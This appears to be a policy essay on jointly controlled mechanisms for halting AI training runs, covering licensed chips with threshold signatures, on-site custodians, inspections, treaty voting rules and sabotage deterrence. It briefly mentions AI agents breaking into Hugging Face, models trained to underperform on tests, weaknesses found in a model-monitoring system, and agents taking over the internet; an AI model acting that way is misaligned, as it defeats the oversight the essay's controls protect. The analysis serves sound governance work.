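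A licence of this kind turns a chip on without checking what it computes, so a developer could win approval for a harmless run and then use the chips for a different one. Petrie and colleagues propose a broader design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could prevent this. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out and can block work that breaks the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such check. Every device sends its data with a tally of the computation used to produce it, which makes it harder for a developer to pass off one huge run as several small ones.

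### How three of five key holders make one signature

A threshold signature is a single cryptographic signature that is valid only if at least k of n key holders take part, and the chip checks it against a single public key. Designers can get much the same effect by having the chip count separate signatures, as the sample code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* does.

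The mathematics starts from a method for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. Suppose that the secret key is 7, and make it the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The five key holders receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them can work out the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and the last three would calculate 10 × 22 − 15 × 31 + 6 × 42 = 7. Two key holders can learn nothing about the key from their heights, because a parabola through their two points could cross the vertical axis at any height.

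If three key holders pooled their shares like this, whoever did the sum would know the whole key and could sign alone from then on. A threshold signature avoids that. Let m be a number calculated from the text of the licence, and suppose that a valid signature is 7m. The first three key holders each multiply m by their own share and publish 10m, 15m and 22m. Anyone can then combine the results:

3(10m) − 3(15m) + 22m = 7m

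In this simplified version, anyone could find the key by dividing by m. Real schemes use very large numbers and replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The key holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that no computer ever contains the whole key.

To replace a member, the key holders can issue new shares without changing the chips, which matters if the public key is permanently built into them. But the old shares would still work with one another, so three former key holders who had kept theirs could still sign licences.

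### A 90-day run on seven-day licences

Suppose a licence needs signatures from three of five key holders and lasts seven days. A 90-day training run then needs 13 licences. On day 30, three key holders decide that the partly trained model is dangerous. The other two cannot renew the licence without them, so the chips stop when it expires at the end of day 35. In the worst case, the danger appears just after a renewal and training continues for seven more days, about 8% of the run.

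The length of the licence determines how long a dangerous run can continue, and also how easily a broken connection can stop a safe one:

| Licence length | Licences needed | Longest training after three refusals | Chance that a three-day communications failure interrupts the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 1 day (1% of the run) | 99% |
| 7 days | 13 | 7 days (8%) | 40% |
| 30 days | 3 | 30 days (33%) | 7% |
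| 90 days | 1 | 90 days (100%) | 0% |

The last column assumes that the key holders sign each licence just as the previous one expires, and that the data centre loses all contact with them for three days, starting at a random point in the run. Signing three days early would protect the run from such a failure. But each day earlier that they sign is also another day that a dangerous run could continue. If they discovered a danger just after signing three days early, ten days of training would already be approved.

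Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore contact by satellite or carry the licences to the site on a storage device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives examples of one to three months for the updates that carry a chip's rules. Refusing to renew a three-month licence would not stop a 90-day training run, because the run would end before the refusal took effect.

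A licence that covers a number of operations instead of a number of days lets the owner leave chips idle and save up permission for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring reports of chip usage. A secure clock inside the device would avoid the problem, but it would be one more component to protect.

Even seven days is slow for an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began requiring staff who receive an alarm to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Expiring licences limit how long a dangerous run can last, but key holders would also need a faster way to stop one.

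### Lost keys, stolen keys and secret licences

With five key holders, changing the number of signatures has these effects:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a run | Keys the group can lose and still sign | Keys a thief needs | Chance of an accidental interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 45% |

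For the last column, suppose that each key holder independently fails to answer one renewal in a hundred and a 90-day run needs 12 renewals. Requiring all five signatures would accidentally interrupt nearly half of all safe runs.

A lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal. If one of the five key holders loses its key and three signatures are still required, two refusals are enough to stop a run. The chance of an accidental interruption then rises from 0.01% to 0.7%. If a second key is lost, all three remaining key holders must sign every time, and the chance rises to 30%. After a third loss, nobody can issue a licence, and every chip that depends on the key stops permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

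A stolen key gives the thief a permanent approval. A government that held one key and stole two more could license its own runs indefinitely. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

Three of the five key holders could also license a run without telling the other two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar trick, in which a few states publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. The paper suggests keeping each key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting updates, but leaves the details to further research. Proving that nobody signed a licence is much harder than proving that somebody did, so designers could instead make the chips accept only licences from a register that all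 five key holders can read.

### What existed by late 2026

Chip licensing became prominent in 2024, when two American research organisations published versions of the idea. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describe the RAND Corporation's "offline licensing", under which a chip would need a licence to operate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a similar "operating license". According to Axios, CNAS thought the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip contained the mechanism.

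Proposals for several signatories followed. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggests licensing a small amount of training at a time and requiring signatures from N of M "governors". The flexHEG reports of April 2025 work out the engineering in more detail and consider giving several states control of the rules.

Progress on hardware has been slower than supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* was still proposing a development programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million. It estimated that a tamper-evident enclosure would take two to ten person-years of work and that designing the second processor would take 10 to 40. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no multi-party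 prototype, and Petrie's security blocks exist only on paper.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a global "pause button" partly from licensed chips. It concedes that some of the necessary mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely, and Aguirre argues that the relevant AI chips have the hardware for a first version of the lock. CNAS thinks existing mechanisms would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Both may be right, because a lock that is good enough for a company that mostly obeys the law may not be good enough for a government with physical possession of the chips. Petrie's blocks are meant for the government case. He estimates that 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a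 widely used AI chip.

American legislation has focused on where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location checks a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they had been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

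The industry has given conflicting answers about whether even this much is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's tracking requirement would not make a training run depend on anyone's consent, let alone that of several governments.

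### Custodians and circuit breakers

Governments could put people and switches into data centres much sooner than they could replace the chips. They could copy the American detachments at allied bases, which hold the nuclear weapons that the host's air force would need but take their orders from Washington.

Suppose the training chips in a data centre draw their power through a circuit breaker, and each of the five key holders posts a team beside it. The breaker stays closed, letting power through, only while at least three teams have confirmed within the past week that their governments approve of the run. Any three teams can also open it at any time, cutting the power. The operator would get perhaps an hour's warning to save the model weights, and the cooling and fire protection would have their own power supply. The backup generators would have to feed the chips through the same breaker.

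Staffing would be cheap by AI industry standards. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so two posts for each of five key holders would take about 50. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year, which is less than the cost of renting 16,384 chips for five days at the early-2024 price.

This version works with chips that developers have already installed, and governments do not have to trust a complicated circuit that a rival may have designed. It can also stop a run in an hour instead of a week. But it stops everything on the circuit, so the operator would have to keep hospital records and other ordinary work on separate machines.

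The main weakness, which also worried American officials in Turkey, is that the host's troops could overpower 50 unarmed foreigners in minutes. Its engineers could then wire around the breaker. The Pentagon's old test of custody was that an ally should need an act of force to take a weapon. Meeting that test would still have some value, because the other governments would know at once that the host had broken the agreement, but the chips would keep running. Licensed chips would stop within a week of a seizure, since three of the five signatures would have to come from governments that the host had just provoked. Custodians could therefore provide a fast shutdown, and licences could protect against seizure once chips with secure locks were available.

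In the meantime, the custodians would need seals and cameras as well as a breaker. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of their system to depend heavily on locks, simple sensors and seals that show when a cabinet has been opened. Inspectors already use such seals under nuclear treaties, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that people have reportedly defeated some. The custodians should also keep written instructions for responding to an ambiguous intrusion, which the isolated American officer in Turkey in 1975 apparently lacked.

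### What the key holders need to know

A key holder judging a proposed run would need to know at least how much computation it will use, what kind of training it involves, what tools the model will be able to operate, and what precautions the developer has taken. The most useful new evidence at each renewal would be the partly trained model's test results.

As Sastry and colleagues point out, leading companies increasingly keep even the amount of computation they use secret, because rivals could use it to estimate how much they would have to spend to catch up. A leak from one of five governments could speed up the race that the agreement was meant to slow.

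Hardware could confirm some facts without revealing the details. For example, a flexHEG device could certify that a run had used less than an agreed amount of computation without giving the exact figure. It could also run a test and release only the score, so that the evaluator would not see the model and the developer would not see the questions. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have already built a prototype of such a test with existing security features.

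Blind tests would suit a group of key holders particularly well. Each holder could write its own questions, so the five would not depend on a single laboratory's report, and the developer could not train the model to pass. But making tests robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem, according to Petrie and colleagues.

The developer could also keep records that nobody reads unless a dispute arises. The system would copy the chips' memory at random moments and store a short digital fingerprint of each copy where the developer could not alter it. If the key holders became suspicious, auditors could demand the copies, check them against the fingerprints and reconstruct what the chips had been doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests releasing records to regulators after a delay, when the secrets in them would be less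 valuable. Delayed records would help punish a violation but would arrive too late for a weekly decision.

Sastry and colleagues suggested researching mathematical proofs known as zero-knowledge proofs. According to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, applying these proofs to AI still takes so much computation that they suit only narrow uses.

None of these methods can show what someone will do with the results. Petrie and colleagues explain that a device cannot detect whether a search for flaws in a computer system is meant to repair them or exploit them. Key holders will have to judge intentions from other evidence, such as interviews, intelligence and the developer's past conduct.

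### Inspections and drills

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and decide how often to visit by calculating how long the country would need to make enough for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that neither method works for AI, because computations leave no physical traces in a chip and nobody can predict AI progress well enough to calculate a safe interval between visits. AI inspectors would do better to focus on checking whether the lock is intact.

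They could start by taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them under a microscope with the approved design, as Petrie recommends. If one chip in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If one in ten had been altered, a sample of 29 would be enough. Sampling is therefore likely to catch tampering on the scale that a large training run would need, but it could easily miss a handful of altered chips.

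Governments would also worry that whoever designed the lock had left a secret way to open it, or to close it on everyone else. An open design they could all examine would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that, if this were not enough, two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. In its example, the security equipment would then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

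Inspectors should visit without warning. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the Chip Security Act for listing "periodic" inspections as one way to comply, because an operator who knows the date can remove the evidence first. An operator could not easily hide 16,384 chips overnight, but it could disconnect a cable that bypassed the breaker.

Key holders should also pay outsiders to attack the lock. Anthropic had good reason to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring its own AI models, but METR spent three weeks attacking that system and found several that nobody had known about, according to Axios.

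The most convincing test would be to stop a real run. Once in every 90-day run, the key holders could let a licence expire without telling the operator when, confirm from the power meters that the chips had gone idle, and then let the developer resume from its saved weights. A one-day halt would use about 1% of the schedule. In another drill, the key holders could cut the data centre's connections and see whether a courier could deliver the next licence before the old one expired.

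The key holders would also have to practise the decision. Evaluators could give them invented test results that suggested danger, with some evidence missing and the developer disputing the rest, and time their response. The ministers or officials who would decide in a real case should take part themselves, because in NATO's exercises stand-ins usually played the leaders, and players tended to skip the hardest decisions.

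## Appointing the key holders and settling how they decide

If a lock needs three signatures out of five, someone still has to decide which five governments hold the keys. NATO hardly had to choose, because the United States owned every warhead and so always had a say, and the other party was whichever ally supplied the missile, aircraft or crew. Both wanted the weapon to work in a war and feared the same enemy. The key holders for AI training would probably include the United States and China, which compete with each other and own their chips separately.

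### Key holders who compete with each other

A key holder that competes with an AI developer gains whenever that developer's training run stops, even if the run is safe, whereas Britain had nothing to gain by blocking a Thor launch it wanted. In the earlier voting examples, the key holder with a stake only overlooked danger in its own runs, but a rival might also claim that a safe run is dangerous.

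If only the two rivals held keys, each could either block the other's safe runs or protect its own dangerous ones, depending on whether halting a run took one key or both. Adding neutral key holders could avoid both problems. Suppose the United States and China hold one key each, three states that both of them trust hold the rest, and any three can halt a run. Either rival would then need two neutrals to stop the other's run, and the three neutrals together could stop a run by either rival. The neutrals would decide every dispute between the two powers, so choosing them might be the hardest part of the negotiation. Each power could strike names from a long list until three remained.

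The list of key holders might be short. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, wants Taiwan and the Netherlands in any agreement because they control crucial parts of the AI chip supply chain. Either could back its vote by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, though this would work as slowly as withholding spare parts for Thor missiles. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and the Netherlands is an American ally.

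A halt could also apply to everyone, so that a government which objected falsely to a rival's training run would have to stop its own. This would discourage false objections between equally advanced governments, but a government a year behind would lose little from a halt on models it could not yet train.

Rival powers would probably accept a foreign veto only if each feared the other's training more than it valued its own.

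### Two powers, a coalition or an international body

An agreement between the United States and China alone would be the simplest, and it would cover the countries that lead in chips, research and finished models. But with only two key holders, nobody could break a tie, and every other country would depend on the two countries' decisions.

*Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) proposes that mid-sized countries pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to train advanced models of their own. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity. A small group would start the partnership and share the main decisions, and others could join later. Members would have a say in how the partnership trained and tested its models, but not in anyone else's training. Europe also has only about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States. The partnership might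 help an off switch most by giving friendly governments practice in halting a real training run together before any rival joined.

An international body could carry out inspections even if it held no key. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, compared who inspects under different arms control agreements. The number of parties to an agreement best predicted who inspected, and international institutions played a disproportionate part in agreements between adversaries. For AI, they recommend that governments begin by overseeing individual laboratories directly while preparing a multilateral institution. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements, including how to balance power between nations. Separating the inspectors from the voters would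 help with that balance, because a government that lost a vote could not blame a rival's inspectors.

### What one government could halt in 2026

The clearest recent example of a government halting advanced AI involved no vote. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national.

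The order was a letter issued under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models. The company could not check the nationality of all its users, so it switched off both new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone.

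The department exempted a list of trusted partners within about two weeks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that it removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the reason given for the order proved overstated. If so, this was a false halt, and the department that made the mistake corrected it fairly quickly. The European organisations that lost a tool for finding their own weaknesses had no part in imposing or lifting the restrictions.

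One department could issue the order alone, which made it fast but also meant that nobody outside the government could test the evidence. The administration did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any intention of creating a licensing requirement for new models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whose argument appears in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), concludes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

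The order stopped people from using finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, although its foreign researchers' loss of access to its best models could have disrupted that work. Anthropic itself had proposed something similar in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

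In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would let the government block risky training as well. The legislation would also make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

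Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Under his plan, the American government would hold the only key to American training. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps and warned that compliance would be difficult to verify. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither government has to wait for the other's reply before it acts.

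On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four aims is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham has not specified who would step in, or how many governments would have to agree. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, and those would be a natural place to answer both questions.

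If the main AI powers all had national laws like the one Amodei wants, they could promise to use them together. The decision would be joint, but no dual key would enforce it. Each government would still control its own switch, as the United States controlled the cruise missiles at Greenham Common.

### Who could order a joint halt

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed decision rules. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and describe most of its numbers as guesses. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of a ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as typical of regulatory proposals. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² operations before starting them. A new International Superintelligence Agency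 could pause one of these runs, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour.

The agency would have a director-general and an executive council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Each state would have one vote and none would have a veto, so the United States and China could both vote against a measure and lose. Klaus Knorr's scheme for NATO's shared fleet would also have let non-nuclear states outvote the nuclear powers. Being outvoted matters less with an AI off switch, because the majority can stop a computer program but cannot start a war with another country's missiles.

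The draft does not specify whether the director-general or the council would order a pause. The director-general could act within minutes, while the council's 15 governments could take days, so a final treaty would have to settle this. The pause would last until the agency judged the run safe, so a deadlock would keep the run stopped.

The treaty's limits have a different default. In an emergency the director-general could tighten them at once, but the tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council agreed to keep them. The council cannot meet without ten of its 15 members, so six governments could restore the looser limits by staying away. It would be safer to keep an emergency limit in force until the council voted to remove it.

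Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, which would let whoever issues chip licences halt training by refusing to renew them. They suggest that either a national regulator or a treaty body could issue the licences. Control would be joint only if a treaty body issued them. If an American regulator alone could license the chips, the United States would have sole control, as it has over the codes for its bombs in Europe.

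Designers could also let a minority of governments trigger a collective off switch. If 30% of a 15-member council were enough, five governments could stop a run, and no majority could shield a dangerous project. But five governments that had fallen behind could keep stopping the leaders. One version would also let any state attack a data centre on its own, in case a hostile group captures the agency. The data centres would be built far from towns so that an attack would kill fewer people.

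*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of votes. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and fear of this would discourage such bids.

| | Draft treaty | Compute Pause Button | Minority switch with unilateral attack | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt | An international agency; single states as a last resort | Whoever issues chip licences | A minority of members; any state able to attack | Any state able to sabotage |
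| Votes needed | Not specified for pausing a run; a majority for inspections | Depends on the licensing body | About 30% | None |
| Evidence | Saved models, training code, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Amount of computation | Monitoring of shared data centres | Each state's own intelligence |
| Speed | No set time for a pause; a vote after 24 hours on urgent rule changes | When the current licence runs out | As soon as enough members act | As fast as a state can attack |
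| If a member leaves or seizes chips | A year to remove or disable them, then possible force | The chips stop without new licences | Remote shutdown, then possible attack | The threat of sabotage remains |

### What should trigger a halt

A treaty's trigger is the event that sets off an inspection or an obligation. Schwab, a researcher in an Uppsala University project on arms control and AI, compares triggers in nuclear, chemical and biological agreements made since 1963 and signed by at least one of the United States, Russia and China. Schwab asks whether nuclear agreements have a distinct design, and whether that design could transfer to a technology that inspectors cannot physically examine in the same way. A related project, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, scores 31 arms control agreements on six features, including whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

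That difference matters more between rivals than between allies. Asking to inspect a rival's data centre amounts to an accusation. A government might not ask, to avoid a quarrel, or might ask constantly to slow its competitor down. If inspections happen without a request, no government has to accuse another.

The draft treaty uses both kinds of trigger. Inspectors would continuously monitor declared data centres. To visit a suspected secret site, they would need approval from a majority of the council, and the host would then have 24 hours to let them in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Both the accused government and its accuser would have to approve the inspectors. The treaty requires the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors ready, because the accused could otherwise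 use up the 24 hours by rejecting names.

Deciding what the inspectors should look for is harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have them check the amount of computation against a limit, because computation is easy to count and tests for dangerous abilities can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Rivals would also find a count harder to dispute than a test result. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods steadily reduce the amount needed to build a dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have experts lower the limit whenever tests showed that developers could reach the same ability with less computation.

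This moves the argument over test results to the general limit, where governments have somewhat less reason to defend a particular run. Key holders could go further and make runs pause automatically at agreed amounts of computation, or after failing an agreed test, and require a vote to resume. No government would then have to accuse another to stop a run, and any government that wanted the training to continue would have to explain why it was safe.

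The draft treaty has the opposite default for the smaller runs that developers must report. If the agency has not replied after 30 days, the developer may begin. This would be a poor rule for the largest runs, but it is tolerable for runs well below the ban's threshold, because a missed danger should do less harm and the agency can extend its review as often as it needs to.

### How long a decision can take

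METR offers one way to judge whether these procedures are fast enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it measured the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that AI models complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would grow by these amounts during each step:

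| Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| The council seeks consensus before voting on an urgent rule | 24 hours | 0.6% |
| A government complains, hears an explanation, wins a vote and gets inspectors in | About 1 week | 5% |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | 9% |
| The agency's silence becomes approval | 30 days | 21% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 46% to 77% |
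| Members move their chips into declared data centres | 120 days | 114% |
| A member gives notice and leaves | 12 months | Tenfold |

These figures describe the whole industry when developers are free to compete, and a working halt would slow the trend. They also measure ability, not danger, and a single model may improve faster or slower than the trend during its training. Still, they suggest that voting is not the main source of delay, since a council that votes after 24 hours will face almost the same technology it started discussing. Moving the chips, changing the treaty and letting members withdraw all take longer.

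Treaty changes are especially slow. The draft treaty's members would review it every three years, and a single member's objection would block an amendment to the main text. At METR's rate, task length would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. That extrapolation isn't a literal forecast, but it shows why the drafters let the agency change the limits without amending the treaty.

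Gathering evidence may take longer than voting on it. In September Amodei said that a misbehaving group of AI agents might become able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Key holders who spent three months arguing over test results would use up a quarter to a half of that time. The harm from such a delay depends on whether the training run is stopped while the governments argue. Stopping it costs money and perhaps gives up a lead over a rival, but letting it continue could allow the danger to grow.

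This is also why Amodei's waiting period makes sense. A stronger model would go unused, at least for AI research, while evaluators examined it. The wait would also give other governments time to object, although his plan gives them no vote. Fourteen days would be tight even for a single national regulator. Two or three months would let several governments run their own tests and compare the results.

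### Leaving the agreement or seizing the chips

Under the Thor agreement, Britain could have left on six months' notice after the first five years, and the Americans would have taken their warheads home. But a state that leaves an AI agreement would still have its chips, unless the agreement provides for their removal.

Under the draft treaty, a member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large clusters of chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, while inspectors watched. A country that left would therefore lose most of its AI industry. That should deter casual exits, but the process depends on cooperation from a government that has just declared the treaty a threat to its supreme interests. The MIRI team points out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite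 crippling sanctions.

The year's notice is also a weakness, because it is long enough for four 90-day training runs. A better rule would switch off the departing state's largest clusters on the day it gave notice and use the rest of the year to remove them. If the state changed its mind, it could have them back.

Chips that need licences to run would make it easier to respond if a state left the arrangement or seized a data centre. If a state left, the remaining key holders would stop signing licences for its chips and replace their own key shares so that its share no longer counted. Refusing to sign would also work if troops seized a data centre overnight, as American officials feared Turkish troops might seize nuclear weapons in 1975. It would fail if the state could break the chips' locks or had kept enough old chips without locks.

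A state might also leave without giving notice because it believed it could finish a decisive model before anyone stopped it. The MIRI team expects other governments to try to sabotage such a project. But if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race, and the treaty could collapse even if only one member had cheated.

### Sabotage instead of consent

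Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already deter one another without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would spy on its rivals' AI projects and disrupt any that seemed about to give its owner a decisive advantage. It might start with a cyberattack to corrupt a training run, and if that failed, it could attack the power supply or the data centre itself. They want states to announce in advance how they would respond, so that the danger of escalation is clearer, and to build large data centres away from cities, so that fewer people would be harmed.

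Sabotage has advantages as a way to stop AI training. It needs no inspectors, locked chips or agreed evidence. No rival can veto it, and it still works after a treaty breaks down. It can also be used against a state that refuses to join any agreement.

Yet it also lets any one capable state halt a run, so the most alarmed or most hostile government decides for everyone. That government relies on its own spies, and the developer gets no chance to prove them wrong. After an ordered halt, the developer can resume from its saved weights, but a missile destroys the chips and may kill the people working on them. The victim might retaliate, and if both states had nuclear weapons, a mistaken halt could do more harm than the training run would have.

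The threat also weakens as states adapt to it. A government that expects an attack can bury its data centres, disconnect them from outside networks or spread the training over many sites. Each step would also make inspection harder. Smaller countries mostly cannot sabotage a superpower's AI project, so they would have no means of stopping one.

The draft treaty keeps sabotage as a last resort but attaches conditions. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone, using cyberattacks, seizures or military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member would have to try sanctions and other pressure first. The member would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the attack, and stop once the agency certified that the danger was over. Other members would promise not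 to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The council would review the attack afterwards and could punish the member if it found the attack unjustified.

Those conditions are useful because a state under attack would at least know what its attacker wanted. But the promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep when it was needed, right after a country's data centre had been bombed. In October 1962 the United States planned a much smaller form of sabotage. It told the Americans stationed with the Jupiter missiles to disable them if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authority. Those Americans were already inside the bases under an agreement with the host country. Custodians at a data centre could similarly use a circuit breaker to stop a training run, without anyone firing a missile at the building, as long as the host's troops did not overpower them first.
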